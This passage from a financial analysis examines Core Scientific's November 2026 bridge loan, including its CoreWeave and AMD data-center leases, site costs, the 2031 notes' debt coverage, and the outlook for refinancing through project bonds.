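Core Scientific keeps its projects in separate groups of subsidiaries. Core Scientific Finance I owns the companies that hold the six buildings leased to CoreWeave, and it issued the 2031 notes. The November bridge loan has different borrowers, Finance II and Finance III, so the money is probably not funding the CoreWeave buildings.

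The two borrowers have two holding companies above them, Core Scientific Finance Holding II and Core Scientific Finance Holding III, according to Basis Desk. Finance I also has a holding company above it. By repeating that structure, Core Scientific seems to have prepared both new borrowers to issue their own project bonds.

Identifying their sites takes some inference. Pecos must be among them, because the lenders would otherwise have had no reason to cap spending there. Cape Fear Advisors notes that any fee a tenant pays to end its lease early has to go towards repaying the bridge loan, so the projects also seem to have tenants. Core Scientific's only large leases outside the CoreWeave buildings come from its July 2026 agreement with AMD.

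The best clue to why there are two borrowers comes from Core Scientific's July earnings call. When an analyst asked how the company would finance the AMD projects, chief financial officer Jim Nygaard described bonds issued by two kinds of special-purpose companies, according to the transcript in Statementdog's *Core Scientific Inc (CORZ) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿* (2026). One kind would hold buildings that AMD leases directly. The other would hold buildings leased to another company, with AMD backing the rent.

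One of the borrowers probably holds the direct AMD projects at Pecos, Hunt County and Muskogee, and the other the AMD-backed projects at Auburn and Dalton. Either could also own land that has no tenant yet. Which company holds which projects matters little to the bridge lenders, because both are borrowers on the same loan.

Dalton, Georgia, and Muskogee, Oklahoma, each have buildings for CoreWeave under Finance I and newer projects under the AMD agreement, so a project's town isn't enough to identify its borrower.

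### How the CoreWeave contracts work

The CoreWeave buildings show how Core Scientific turns a mining site into a rented data center, and how much of the cost a tenant can take on. Core Scientific charges rent on IT capacity, which is the power that reaches the customer's computers. IT capacity is smaller than gross power, the total electricity a site may draw, because cooling and other equipment use some of it.

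In April, Core Scientific gave these figures for the six buildings:

| Building | IT capacity | Gross power | Completion expected in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Austin, Texas | 16.5 MW | 20 MW | Finished in 2024 |
| Denton, Texas | 262 MW | 394 MW | Second half of 2026 |
| Dalton 1, Georgia | 30 MW | 50 MW | First half of 2026 |
| Dalton 4, Georgia | 145 MW | 220 MW | First half of 2027 |
| Marble, North Carolina | 65 MW | 117 MW | First half of 2026 |
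| Muskogee, Oklahoma | 70 MW | 100 MW | First half of 2026 |
| **Total** | **588.5 MW** | **901 MW** | |

On average, the buildings need about 1.5 megawatts of gross power for each megawatt of IT capacity. The company describes some of its newer sites in gross power and others in IT capacity, so this ratio helps in comparing them.

Construction has gone fairly well. Core Scientific was billing for 243 megawatts in early May and 437 by mid-July, when it had largely finished every CoreWeave campus except Dalton 4. By November it was billing for 485. The 48 megawatts added since July are almost exactly what one of Dalton 4's three data halls would provide, and the other two would account for the roughly 100 megawatts still in testing. In July the company expected to complete Dalton 4 in early 2027.

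CoreWeave's contracts run for 12 years, except at Austin, where the term is seven. It can extend the longer ones twice, by five years each time. The base fee is $100 a month for each kilowatt, rising by 3.5% a year, and CoreWeave also pays for the electricity. Leaving out Austin, which has slightly different terms, the first full year's fees are:

572,000 kW × $100 × 12 = $686.4 million

With the yearly increases, 12 years of fees come to about $10.0 billion. Austin adds less than $0.2 billion. Core Scientific also estimates about $10 billion, but describes that figure as net of the rent it expects to give back. Deducting that rent would lower the calculated total to about $9.2 billion, so the company either rounded up substantially or counted other charges.

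Core Scientific gives rent back because CoreWeave paid for most of the construction. At sites other than Austin, CoreWeave covers the direct costs of building and fitting out the space, within an agreed budget. It then recovers up to $1.5 million per megawatt by paying only half the base fee until the credit runs out. Half the fee is $50,000 per megawatt a month at first, so with yearly increases the credit lasts about 29 months. CoreWeave gets a smaller credit in the last two months of the term.

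The main credits can't exceed about $859 million in total, less than 16% of the $5.5 billion Core Scientific expected the six buildings to cost. By April, Core Scientific and CoreWeave had together put in about $4.4 billion, or 80% of the expected cost. Under a different arrangement for one expansion at Denton, Core Scientific pays $104.4 million of the cost itself, or $1.5 million for each of 69.6 megawatts.

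Because of these credits and US accounting rules, Core Scientific's reported revenue is higher than the cash it would collect early in the contracts. Nygaard explained in July that the company spreads the revenue from the whole contract evenly over the term, so its figure of more than $700 million a year includes some of the later, higher rent. In the first year, the base fees on 485 megawatts are only about $585 million. Credits offset half of most of those fees, so the company would collect around $300 million in cash. Earnings based on reported revenue therefore probably overstate how much it can put towards new buildings over the next two years.

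CoreWeave also has some protection against delay. If a building is more than 30 days late, Core Scientific owes it $20,000 a day, rising to $30,000 a day after 60 days. After 120 days, CoreWeave can cancel the order for that building. The clause excludes delays that CoreWeave causes or that Core Scientific can't control. At Dalton 4, where first-year base fees are $174 million, cancellation would put far more money at risk than the daily charges.

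Core Scientific has also promised the 2031 noteholders to cover any shortfall in the money needed to finish the CoreWeave buildings. An overrun at Dalton 4 could therefore take cash that the parent would otherwise spend on the AMD sites, even though the buildings belong to separate subsidiaries.

### The old $3.5 billion figure and the failed takeover

Some press reports still value the CoreWeave contracts at $3.5 billion. That figure dates from June 2024, when the two companies announced their first 12-year agreements, for about 200 megawatts. It was right for that capacity, which brings in $3.5 billion over 12 years at the same base fee and with the same yearly increases.

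CoreWeave then rented more space several times. In February 2025 it added 70 megawatts through the Denton expansion, and Core Scientific raised its estimate of total revenue to more than $10 billion. Reports that put the figure at $3.5 billion probably copied an old description of the company. The mistake is serious for anyone judging Core Scientific's debts, because its 2031 notes alone total $3.3 billion.

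In July 2025 CoreWeave also agreed to buy Core Scientific, its landlord, for about $9 billion in CoreWeave shares. Some large Core Scientific shareholders thought the price was too low, and the offer lost value as CoreWeave's shares fell. Core Scientific's shareholders rejected the offer on 30 October 2025. This left the company free to lease space to others, but it had to raise the money for new buildings itself.

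### What AMD has committed to

AMD agreed to lease space from Core Scientific so that buyers of its AI chips would have somewhere to install them. The companies jointly announced more than 500 megawatts of capacity starting in 2027, expandable to 2.5 gigawatts. Reuters' *AMD signs AI data center deal with Core Scientific* (2026) led with the 2.5-gigawatt figure.

Tenants have firmly committed to lease 529 megawatts of IT capacity for 15 years, about 22% of the larger number. AMD leases 377 megawatts directly. An unnamed cloud provider leases the other 152 megawatts with AMD's backing, according to Mugglehead.

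AMD has triple-net leases, under which the tenant pays property taxes, insurance and maintenance on top of the rent. The cloud provider has modified gross leases, under which the landlord pays some of the running costs. AMD guarantees the cloud provider's rent for the full 15 years. Sullivan said AMD would not get the right to take over Core Scientific's ownership stake in those projects, a right some other guarantors in the industry have obtained.

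AMD has the exclusive right, but no obligation, to reserve the remaining 1,925 megawatts at Pecos, Hunt County and Muskogee until 28 December 2028, under certain conditions. Core Scientific doesn't yet have all the power for this capacity, and expects to supply it through new grid connections and generators on its own land. The extra capacity would cost $21 billion to $23 billion to build, at the company's current estimate of building costs.

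Because AMD's option is exclusive, Core Scientific may have to turn away other tenants while AMD decides. Sullivan argued that AMD's deadlines for deciding fit well with the dates when power should become available. The option is a reasonable sign of AMD's interest, but a lender has no reason to count it as rental income.

Core Scientific expects more than $14 billion in base revenue from the firm leases, with rent rising by 2.5% a year. That implies rent of at least $780 million in the first full year, or about $1.48 million per megawatt. CoreWeave's rent starts at $1.2 million per megawatt, so AMD and its cloud customer will pay nearly a quarter more.

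But Core Scientific has to pay for these buildings itself. It estimates that they will cost $11 million to $12 million per megawatt, compared with the roughly $1.5 million per megawatt it ultimately pays for most of the CoreWeave space. Its building cost per megawatt is therefore at least seven times as high, while the rent it receives has risen by less than a quarter. The first year's rent will be about 13% of the construction cost, before interest and any running costs it has to pay. Having to pay for construction itself explains much of the company's need for a bridge loan, and for several billion dollars of bonds after it.

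### Where the AMD projects stand

The division by site comes from ServerNews' *AMD станет крупным клиентом Core Scientific* (2026), which cites the trade publication Datacenter Dynamics. Core Scientific described the stages and dates on its July call. The costs below assume $11.5 million per megawatt, the middle of the company's estimate.

| Project | IT capacity | Tenant | Stage in July 2026 | Delivery expected | Estimated cost |
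|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pecos, Texas | 185 MW | AMD | Building shell nearly finished, equipment arriving | From first half of 2027 | $2.13 billion |
| Auburn, Alabama | 32 MW | Cloud provider, AMD guarantee | Between design and construction | From first half of 2027 | $0.37 billion |
| Dalton phase 3, Georgia | 120 MW | Cloud provider, AMD guarantee | Between design and construction | Between 2027 and end of 2028 | $1.38 billion |
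| Hunt County, Texas | 110 MW | AMD | Between design and construction | Between 2027 and end of 2028 | $1.27 billion |
| Muskogee, second building | 82 MW | AMD | Between design and construction | Between 2027 and end of 2028 | $0.94 billion |
| **Total** | **529 MW** | | | **All by end of 2028** | **$6.08 billion** |

#### Pecos

Pecos is the largest of the five projects and the furthest along. On the July call, Sullivan described the building as complete, but Nygaard said a little later that it was still some weeks away. Both were presumably talking about the shell. Installing and testing the power and cooling equipment takes longer and costs more than building the shell.

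The AMD building probably doesn't need the second 300 megawatts that Core Scientific is seeking at Pecos through Batch Zero. At the usual ratio, its 185 megawatts of IT capacity takes about 278 megawatts of gross power. That fits within the 300 megawatts already operating at the site, but Core Scientific has to switch off its bitcoin miners there as the AMD halls open.

In April, Core Scientific (2026) announced plans to expand the site to 1.5 gigawatts of gross power. Sullivan said in July that the next stage would depend on generating electricity at the site, because the company didn't know when it would get the next 300 megawatts from the grid. The company was in advanced talks with natural gas suppliers and had done early planning for pipelines. AMD can reserve some of this capacity but hasn't leased it, so the expansion gives the bridge lenders little security.

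#### Muskogee

At Muskogee, Core Scientific has a 70-megawatt building for CoreWeave and a second building for AMD. It added a large supply of power there on 13 August by paying about $444.3 million in cash for Polaris DS, a company with a contract for 440 megawatts of gross power from Oklahoma Gas & Electric. Nordqvist (2026) points out in *Core Scientific pays $444 million for 440MW Oklahoma power position* that the deal gave it access to electricity rather than a finished AI data center.

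The price works out to $1.01 million per megawatt of gross power. At the usual ratio, 440 megawatts would support about 293 megawatts of IT capacity, so the power cost roughly $1.5 million for each megawatt that Core Scientific could lease, not including the cost of the data halls it still has to build.

By comparison, Core Scientific paid about $233 million for land and about 430 megawatts of gross power in Hunt County, or $0.54 million per megawatt. Milbank (2026), the seller's law firm, described Polaris's contracted power as in active use, whereas Hunt County will receive its power in stages, which may partly explain the difference in price.

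The AMD building at Muskogee needs about 123 megawatts of gross power. The contract that supplies the CoreWeave building is for only 100 megawatts, so AMD's power has to come from elsewhere. Polaris could supply more than three times what AMD needs, leaving room for other tenants. Core Scientific plans to expand the campus to about 1.5 gigawatts of gross power, or 1.0 gigawatt of IT capacity. AMD's firm lease takes up only 8% of that IT capacity.

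Core Scientific planned to pay for Polaris with cash it already had, and the purchase closed more than three months before it signed the November bridge loan. But spending $444.3 million in August left it with less money for the AMD buildings, which is presumably part of the reason it had to borrow.

#### Hunt County, Dalton and Auburn

AMD's 110-megawatt lease in Hunt County would take about 165 of the site's roughly 430 megawatts of gross power, leaving enough for about 177 more megawatts of IT capacity. Core Scientific had begun pre-construction work there before AMD signed. The lenders' cap on Pecos makes Hunt County more important as a place to spend the bridge money.

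Dalton may run short of power. The local utility has agreed to make commercially reasonable efforts to find Core Scientific up to 450 megawatts from outside providers. About 270 of those are for the two CoreWeave buildings, and the remaining 180 would support 120 megawatts of IT capacity, the amount in the new lease. The utility had signed the first contract with an outside provider by December 2025, but it has not guaranteed the supply.

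Auburn is the smallest project and should be one of the first to open. It may also be one of the easiest to pay for, since its total estimated cost of $368 million is well under half of the first draw.

### How much of this $925 million could pay for

Chief operating officer Matt Brown said in July that the estimate of $11 million to $12 million per megawatt includes construction labor and the equipment that Core Scientific supplies, such as transformers, switchgear, generators and liquid cooling. It also includes design, permits, the grid connection, insurance, testing and a reserve for unexpected costs. Brown didn't mention buying land or an existing power contract, so the $233 million for Hunt County and the $444.3 million for Polaris are probably additional costs.

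The second building at Muskogee makes a convenient example because its cost is close to the size of the first draw:

82 MW × $11 million = $902 million

82 MW × $12 million = $984 million

The $925 million would cover between 94% and 103% of the building's cost. At Pecos, it would cover 42% to 45% of the $2.0 billion to $2.2 billion cost, but the lenders cap spending there at $462.5 million, or around 22% of the cost.

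Across all five projects, $925 million covers about 15% of the total, or slightly less after fees and the interest reserve.

The AMD projects' estimated cost per megawatt of IT capacity is 18% to 29% higher than that of the six CoreWeave buildings, which should cost about $9.3 million per megawatt. The difference may come partly from higher labor and equipment prices and partly from the CoreWeave buildings' use of former mining sites. The estimate could rise again before the company finishes building in 2028. An increase of $1 million per megawatt would add $529 million across the five projects, more than half of the first draw.

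Sullivan said in July that Core Scientific had already made commitments of about $1 billion for the AMD projects, or around $2 million per megawatt. Some of the bridge loan may be going toward those same commitments, because they can include orders the company has placed but not yet paid for. If so, the commitments and the loan together cover less than their combined total, which is about a third of the $6.1 billion.

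Some of the loan could also go to projects without tenants, since the permitted uses seem broad enough to include them. In July Nygaard said Core Scientific was prepared to spend up to about $1 billion on early work for another 500 megawatts before any customer had signed. He said this approach had helped the company win the AMD leases, and Sullivan cited the equipment it had ordered and the contractors already on site as advantages over competitors. The same strategy would leave the company with half-developed sites if demand weakened, so its spending on unleased sites is worth watching in the next quarterly reports.

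The $925 million first draw might last between four and five months, until some time in April 2027. This rough estimate assumes that the AMD projects still need about $5 billion in December 2026 and that Core Scientific spends it evenly until the end of 2028, at $200 million a month. Construction spending is never that even, and the company has other cash, but it probably can't keep building at full speed for all 364 days on the bridge loan alone.

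## How the loan is to be repaid from project bonds

Core Scientific plans to repay the November bridge by selling project bonds in early 2027. It repaid the March bridge in much the same way in the spring, by selling the 2031 notes. That sale is the best guide to the next one, but conditions were easier then. CoreWeave had paid for much of the construction, some of the buildings were already earning rent, and investors were eager to buy.

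### How the 2031 notes replaced the March bridge

Core Scientific announced the bond offering on 21 April 2026, 48 days after it signed the March bridge loan. Under the plan it described that day, the issuer, Finance I, would put some of the $3.3 billion into a reserve account before sending its parent the money to repay the loan.

The bridge came to $1 billion, less than a third of what the notes raised. After the reserve and fees, the parent probably had about $2 billion left for other purposes. It could take out that much because the CoreWeave buildings didn't need most of the money. In effect, Core Scientific borrowed against years of future rent.

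Before the sale, Core Scientific had to gather the collateral under Finance I, so it arranged to move land, ground leases and the CoreWeave contracts into Finance I's subsidiaries. The power contracts stayed with the parent, which agreed to give the subsidiaries the exclusive right to use the electricity. Several of these steps needed the consent of a landlord or a utility, and the company promised to make reasonable efforts to finish them within 60 days of the sale. The next bond may need less of this work, because Finance II and Finance III already exist and owe the bridge loan. They could repay the banks without first sending money to the parent. The banks would give up their claims on the projects at the same time, so that the bondholders could have the first claim.

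The reserve account holds cash to pay interest and principal if the rent arrives late. Reserves like this often cover six months of interest, which would be about $128 million on the 2031 notes.

The parent's promise to cover any shortfall in finishing the CoreWeave buildings is called a completion guarantee, and it has no upper limit. It protects the noteholders from being left with a half-built data center, which earns nothing and is hard to sell. The guarantee excludes Austin because that site was already finished.

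But the parent did not guarantee the notes themselves. If CoreWeave stopped paying rent in 2029, with every building finished, the noteholders could seize the buildings but could not make the parent pay what was still owed. The bridge lenders could make the parent pay, because it guarantees their loan. Replacing the bridge loan with bonds structured like the spring notes would therefore end the parent's liability for a large debt.

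The completion guarantee also ranks behind the parent's secured debts, except where the parent pledged particular contracts and rights to the noteholders. The parent has taken on more secured debt since then, including the $600 million of facilities it arranged in August. Those facilities may also have made the guarantee easier to honor. According to The Energy Mag's *Core Scientific Adds $600M Credit Facilities as AI Buildout Accelerates*, the company expected them to free roughly $300 million of cash tied up in obligations to utilities.

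### How much debt the rent can support

The 2031 notes carry 7.75% interest, or $255.75 million a year. The CoreWeave contracts should bring in about $10 billion in rent over 12 years, an average of $833 million a year, which would be more than three times the interest.

That makes the notes look safer than they are. The rent starts below the average and rises each year, and Core Scientific has to run the buildings, give CoreWeave its rent credits and eventually repay principal. Lenders therefore look at the debt service coverage ratio, which is the cash left after running costs and similar deductions, divided by the interest and principal due in the same year. At 1.0 the project can just pay its lenders, and below that it needs the reserve or outside help.

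Core Scientific gave investors this projection in April, in millions of dollars:

| | 2026 | 2027 | 2028 | 2029 | 2030 | 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue, including electricity | 737 | 1,346 | 1,396 | 1,420 | 1,447 | 1,448 |
| Operating costs | 418 | 761 | 779 | 782 | 787 | 775 |
| Operating income | 319 | 585 | 616 | 638 | 660 | 672 |
| CoreWeave's credits and some maintenance | 165 | 301 | 237 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
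| Interest, at an assumed 8.25% | 147 | 261 | 261 | 255 | 225 | 194 |
| Scheduled principal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 254 | 381 | 381 |
| Cash left over | 6 | 23 | 119 | 97 | 47 | 87 |
| Coverage ratio | 1.0 | 1.1 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Principal still owed at year end | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,300 | 3,046 | 2,665 | 2,285 |

The figures in the title of The Energy Mag's *$737M Revenue vs. $6M Free Cash Flow* (2026) come from the first column. The contrast is real but a little unfair, because much of the revenue is money CoreWeave pays for electricity, which Core Scientific passes on to utilities, and several buildings were due to open only during 2026.

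The 2027 column is a better test, because nearly all the buildings should be open for most of that year. Operating income of $585 million falls to $284 million after CoreWeave's credits and maintenance, and interest takes $261 million of that, leaving $23 million, or about 12 days of base rent. Core Scientific had assumed an interest rate of 8.25%. The actual rate is 7.75%, which saves another $16.5 million a year and raises the remainder to about 20 days of rent. If rent stopped for longer than that, the company would have to draw on its reserve account.

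The repayment schedule fits the contracts well because Finance I owes no principal until 2029, by which time CoreWeave will have used up most of its credits. Finance I then repays up to $381 million a year.

The notes fall due in 2031. Under the April projection, about $2.3 billion, or 69% of the original principal, would still be unpaid at the end of that year. The sum would be larger if the notes mature before the year's last installment. Core Scientific can't repay that much from a single year's rent, so it will have to borrow again.

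Refinancing should be possible if CoreWeave is still paying. Most of its contracts would have six to eight years left, and a year's operating income would be more than a quarter of the remaining debt. New lenders would closely examine Denton, which supplies nearly half the IT capacity. The city owns the land there, and the ground lease ends in 2035 unless Core Scientific extends it along with the power contract.

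The noteholders therefore depend on CoreWeave for the rent until 2031, and then on its reputation with whoever refinances the notes.

### How the bond market changed during 2026

Core Scientific sold the 2031 notes in a very favorable market. US data center developers issued $26.6 billion of speculative-grade bonds for AI projects in the first four months of the year, more than twice the total for all of 2025, according to White & Case's *High yield bond markets ride the data center boom*. In mid-April, Fortune (2026) reported that capital was flowing freely to AI infrastructure, "at least for now".

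Rates kept falling until June, when Applied Digital sold notes with a 7% coupon (the fixed annual interest rate on a bond) for a CoreWeave project. Investors paid full face value, according to Prior (2026) in *Applied Digital (NASDAQ*. Freitas and Gurumurthy (2026) noted in *CoreWeave’s Credit Rebound Drives Cheaper Data Center Funding*, a Bloomberg report, that the 10% rate of the previous November was for another part of the same project.

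By September, the rate for a CoreWeave project was back above 9%. Affiliates of the investment firm Blue Owl and their partners raised $1.1 billion at 9.25% for a data center near Richmond, Virginia. *AI算力融资正被重新定价* (赵), citing Bloomberg, gives 9.25% as both the coupon and the yield. Investors paid 98.5 cents on the dollar, so if 9.25% was the coupon, the yield was slightly higher. CoreWeave had leased all 76 megawatts for 15 years, but the building won't open until 2027 or 2028. The rating agency S&P graded the bond BB-, three steps below investment grade, and named reliance on a single speculative-grade tenant as a key risk. Investors wanted about 2.7 percentage points more than the average for bonds with the same rating.

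Other deals ran into trouble too. CleanSpark had to make concessions that month even with Meta as its tenant. In *Jane Street-Linked Data Center Debt Sours*, Campbell reported that demand was fading for another data center's debt, despite its link to Jane Street, a wealthy trading firm.

CoreWeave's own bonds fell further. Bonds the company had issued in June at 9.675% yielded about 15% in the week ending 16 October, according to a Reuters report cited in EconoTimes' *CoreWeave Bond Yields Rise to About 15% Amid AI Financing Scrutiny* (2026). The price of credit default swaps, which work like insurance against a default, had reached almost 11% a year, so insuring $10 million of CoreWeave's debt for a year would have cost about $1.1 million.

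On 24 November, the day after Core Scientific signed its bridge loan, another CoreWeave bond fell to a record low of 76.6 cents on the dollar. Its yield soon reached 18%, according to Bloomberg figures cited in *CoreWeave Can Now Borrow at 7% With Meta's Name on the Loan* (Ehsan, 2026). The 2031 notes traded at about 93 cents, with a yield of nearly 10%.

The Federal Reserve's quarter-point increase in September explains only a small part of this. Investors had become more worried about how much AI companies were borrowing, and about CoreWeave in particular. CoreWeave owed $35.6 billion at the end of June, and in the second quarter it paid $640 million in net interest on revenue of $2.575 billion. Its debt has since reached about $42.7 billion, more than three times what it was a year earlier, according to 金融界's *认购订单超100亿美元！CoreWeave(CRWV.US)完成43.5亿美元贷款，凭Meta合同与AI芯片担保获投资级定价* (2026). Analysts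 expect it to spend about $46 billion in 2027 and to use up more than $27 billion in cash.

### Why a tenant's credit sets the landlord's borrowing cost

When a single tenant pays all the rent behind a project bond, that tenant's failure could stop the payments to investors. This can happen even if the landlord built the data center on time and runs it perfectly, because a bankrupt company in the US can usually reject leases it no longer wants. The landlord then has to find another tenant, perhaps at a lower rent and while other operators are also giving up space.

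In June, Applied Digital borrowed at 7% for a CoreWeave project. The same week, Cipher Digital was selling $810 million of bonds for a Texas data center that Amazon had leased for 15 years. *Cipher Digital raises $810 million in junk bonds* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that those bonds yielded 6.25%. Both developers were speculative-grade borrowers, so the 0.75-point gap is a fairly clean measure of the extra yield investors demanded for CoreWeave's credit when they felt good about it. The 2.7-point premium on the Richmond bond suggests that they demanded much more by September.

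Holders of the 2031 notes still expect to do much better than CoreWeave's unsecured creditors if it fails. In late November, one measure of CoreWeave's default risk stood at a record 13.14 percentage points a year, which Ehsan translates into a 68% chance of default within five years. Traders usually assume that creditors lose 60 cents on the dollar in a default. Dividing 13.14% by 0.60 gives an annual default rate of about 22%, which compounds to roughly a two-thirds chance over five years. The real chance is probably lower, because investors also want a profit for taking on this risk.

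The 2031 notes yielded roughly 6 points more than overnight rates at the time. If their only serious risk were a CoreWeave default, and investors put the annual chance of one at 22%, the 6 points would cover an expected loss of about 27 cents on the dollar in a default. This crude estimate is consistent with the collateral. The noteholders would have powered, finished buildings to lease to someone else, while CoreWeave's unsecured creditors would share whatever remained after its secured lenders were paid.

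A bankrupt CoreWeave might also keep some of the leases, because it can't serve its own customers without the buildings.

#### Loans backed by Meta's contracts

CoreWeave gets around its own poor credit by borrowing against contracts with stronger customers and pledging the chips that serve them. In March it arranged an $8.5 billion loan of this kind. According to Bloomberg's *CoreWeave Raises $8.5 Billion GPU Loan Backed by Meta Deal* (2026), the Meta contracts behind it were worth at least $19 billion. Moody's rated the loan A3, well within investment grade, and the floating-rate part cost SOFR plus 2.25 percentage points, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave Lands $8.5 Billion GPU-Backed Financing in Latest AI Deal* (2026).

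Two months later, CoreWeave borrowed $3.1 billion against contracts with two customers below investment grade. It paid SOFR plus 4.50 points, according to The Energy Mag's *CoreWeave’s New $3.1B Loan Tests Wider Market for AI Infrastructure Debt*. The borrower was the same and the collateral was similar, so most of the 2.25-point difference probably came from the customers' credit quality. That difference costs about $70 million a year on $3.1 billion.

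The gap was larger still at the start of December. CoreWeave offered lenders a yield of at least 7.6% on a new loan backed by a Meta contract, while its unsecured bonds due in 2032 yielded about 16%, according to 金融界's *CoreWeave以Meta GPU租约抵押寻求43亿美元贷款 收益率7.6%* (2026). Investors placed more than $10 billion of orders. CoreWeave borrowed $4.35 billion and cut the margin from 3.25 points to 3.0.

| Debt | 2026 | Whose payments support it | Price |
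|---|---|---|---|
| CoreWeave chip loan, $8.5 billion | March | Meta | SOFR + 2.25 points (floating part) |
| Core Scientific's 2031 notes, $3.3 billion | April–May | CoreWeave | 7.75% |
| CoreWeave chip loan, $3.1 billion | May | Two speculative-grade customers | SOFR + 4.50 points |
| Cipher Digital bonds, $810 million | June | Amazon | 6.25% |
| Applied Digital bonds, $1.59 billion | June | CoreWeave | 7.00% |
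| Richmond bonds, $1.1 billion | September | CoreWeave | 9.25% |
| CoreWeave chip loan, $4.35 billion | December | Meta | Benchmark + 3.0 points |

Meta has not guaranteed these loans, however. *CoreWeave* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) points out that Meta's duty to pay depends on CoreWeave delivering the computing power. If CoreWeave is late or fails, the lenders may be left with only the chips, which lose value as newer ones appear. How much lenders will advance also depends on who the customer is. Under one earlier CoreWeave loan, they put up 90% of the cost for one class of contract and 75% for another. Press reports identified the customers as Microsoft and OpenAI.

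CoreWeave will use the December loan to buy Nvidia chips for a Dalton data center that it runs with Core Scientific. It can't collect from Meta for those chips unless the building has power and cooling, so it has a strong reason to keep paying rent there even if it cuts back elsewhere. This helps Core Scientific and the holders of the 2031 notes, whose collateral includes both of CoreWeave's Dalton buildings.

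### What bonds for the AMD sites might cost

AMD has investment-grade credit ratings and will either lease the new buildings itself or guarantee the rent, so the next bonds should be easier to sell than another set backed by CoreWeave. The average BB- bond yielded about 6.5% in September, judging by the premium on the Richmond bond, and the 2031 notes yielded almost 10% in late November. It is hard to say how much AMD's backing will help, but a yield of 8% to 9% seems a reasonable guess. CleanSpark's trouble with a Meta lease is a reason not to expect a lower yield, because even a strong tenant doesn't have to pay for a building that never opens.

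If the coupon were 10% instead of 7.75%, the company would pay an extra $22.5 million in interest a year on each $1 billion of bonds, or $112.5 million over five years if it repays no principal early. If bonds covered the full $6.08 billion estimated cost of the five AMD projects, the extra interest would be about $137 million a year, more than a sixth of the first full year's rent.

A higher rate also reduces how much the company can borrow in the first place, which may matter more. The Richmond bond gives a rough guide to what investors will accept. Its lease is worth $2.94 billion over 15 years, or $196 million a year on average, against annual interest of about $102 million. The rent is 1.93 times the interest. AMD and its cloud customer will pay at least $14 billion over 15 years, or an average of $933 million. The last column of this table gives the amount Core Scientific could borrow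 if investors asked for the same ratio:

| Coupon | Annual interest on $6.08 billion | Average rent divided by that interest | Debt at a ratio of 1.93 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.75% | $471 million | 1.98 | $6.3 billion |
| 9% | $547 million | 1.71 | $5.4 billion |
| 10% | $608 million | 1.54 | $4.8 billion |

Bonds could pay for all five projects at an interest rate of 7.75%, but at 10% they would leave Core Scientific more than $1.2 billion short. Investors might well accept a lower ratio from AMD than from CoreWeave, which would reduce the shortfall. Running costs and repayments of principal, which the table leaves out, would increase it.

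Repaying the bridge loan takes much less than these sums. Suppose investors paid 98.5 cents on the dollar, the underwriters charged 1.5% and Core Scientific set aside six months of interest at 10%. The company would keep 92 cents of each dollar borrowed, so it would need to sell about $1.0 billion of bonds to repay $925 million. But that would leave almost nothing for construction, and investors would be lending against buildings the company had no money to finish, so it probably has to sell much more.

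When Core Scientific sold notes in the spring, it had some rent to help pay the interest, because CoreWeave was already paying for about 185 megawatts in March. The AMD buildings will earn nothing until at least 2027. If Core Scientific sold $2.13 billion of bonds to cover the whole cost of Pecos, interest at 10% would be $17.8 million for each month before the first rent, and the company would have to borrow that money too or find it elsewhere. Selling the bonds in stages, starting with Pecos because it should open first, would reduce the interest paid before rent begins.

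### Two readings of the bridge

Sullivan said Core Scientific had secured the loan at an "attractive rate" in an "increasingly selective market", and he expects the project bonds to follow in early 2027.

There is a good case for his view. Core Scientific also used a bridge loan in March, when bonds were selling well. The November loan starts at about 7.7%, while the company's existing bonds yielded almost 10%. Three large banks arranged the loan and presumably looked closely at how the company would repay it.

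The bridge loan's margin has risen by about one point since March. Over roughly the same period, the margin on CoreWeave's loans backed by Meta rose by 0.75 points, from 2.25 in March to 3.0 in December. The loans aren't identical, but the comparison suggests that much of the increase came from a change across the whole market rather than from lenders' view of Core Scientific.

Waiting to sell the bonds could also save money. The Applied Digital project's rate fell from 10% to 7% in seven months, so bond yields can drop quickly as well as rise. The bridge loan's main fees are at most $15.2 million, or about 0.3 points a year if spread over five years on $1 billion of bonds. If the delay lets Core Scientific sell its bonds at 9.5% instead of 10%, the interest saved will more than cover those fees. With a larger bond sale, a smaller drop in the rate would cover them.

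Sceptics can argue that Core Scientific would have had little reason to accept the loan's terms if it could have sold bonds on good ones. In July it had signed leases backed by AMD, the shell at Pecos was nearly finished, and Nygaard had told analysts that bonds would finance the projects. By November it hadn't sold any, and it took a 364-day loan instead, with a rising margin, a limit on spending at Pecos and $200 million that it couldn't yet use. The rate was attractive only compared with the distressed prices of November, because Core Scientific had paid about 1.5 points less in March.

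The banks' willingness to lend is also limited evidence that investors will buy the bonds, because the banks have the parent's guarantee and their loan is small compared with the cost of the buildings. Bond investors would have to lend several times as much for five years or more, probably without that guarantee.

The bond market was still partly open. In the same week that Core Scientific signed the bridge loan, the bitcoin miner MARA expected to complete a $185 million sale of notes tied to its purchase of the Long Ridge power business. Those notes carried an 8.75% coupon and sold at 99 cents on the dollar, according to CoinLab's *MARA prices $185M Long Ridge bond offering at 8.75%* (2026).

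The sale is small, and a power plant is easier to value than an unfinished data center, so CoinLab's figures fit either reading. Investors would still buy a miner's bonds, but at an interest rate that Core Scientific may not have wanted to pay on billions of dollars.

The sceptics are probably right about November. Core Scientific could have sold some bonds, but the yield on its existing notes suggests it would have got a poor price, and Sullivan came close to admitting this in a remark about a selective market. There is no sign, though, that the company launched a sale and had to withdraw it.

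Management has the better argument about what comes next, because AMD's credit should separate the new bonds from the worries about CoreWeave. The market had also improved slightly by early December. CoreWeave's 2032 bonds rose from a low of 71.75 cents to 79.25 cents in about a week, 金融界 reported, although default insurance still cost more than twice as much as in June. A week of gains is limited evidence that the market can support a sale of several billion dollars.

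As of 5 December, Core Scientific had not announced a new bond offering. That meant little so far, because the company had signed the bridge loan only 12 days earlier. If it waited 48 days again, it would launch the bonds around 10 January 2027. A coupon near 8% with no parent guarantee would support Sullivan's account. If the coupon were near 10%, or if investors demanded a parent guarantee, that would suggest the bridge had given the company more time but had not improved the bonds' terms.

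## Whether shareholders are spared, and what happens if the bonds are late

Core Scientific raised $925 million in November without issuing any shares, so the bridge loan has not yet diluted shareholders. The company may still sell shares while the loan is outstanding, but it must put the proceeds towards repaying the loan, with some exceptions.

Without the loan, the company could have raised the same sum by selling new shares. At the closing price of $11.36 on 27 November, it would have had to sell:

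$925,000,000 ÷ $11.36 = 81.4 million shares

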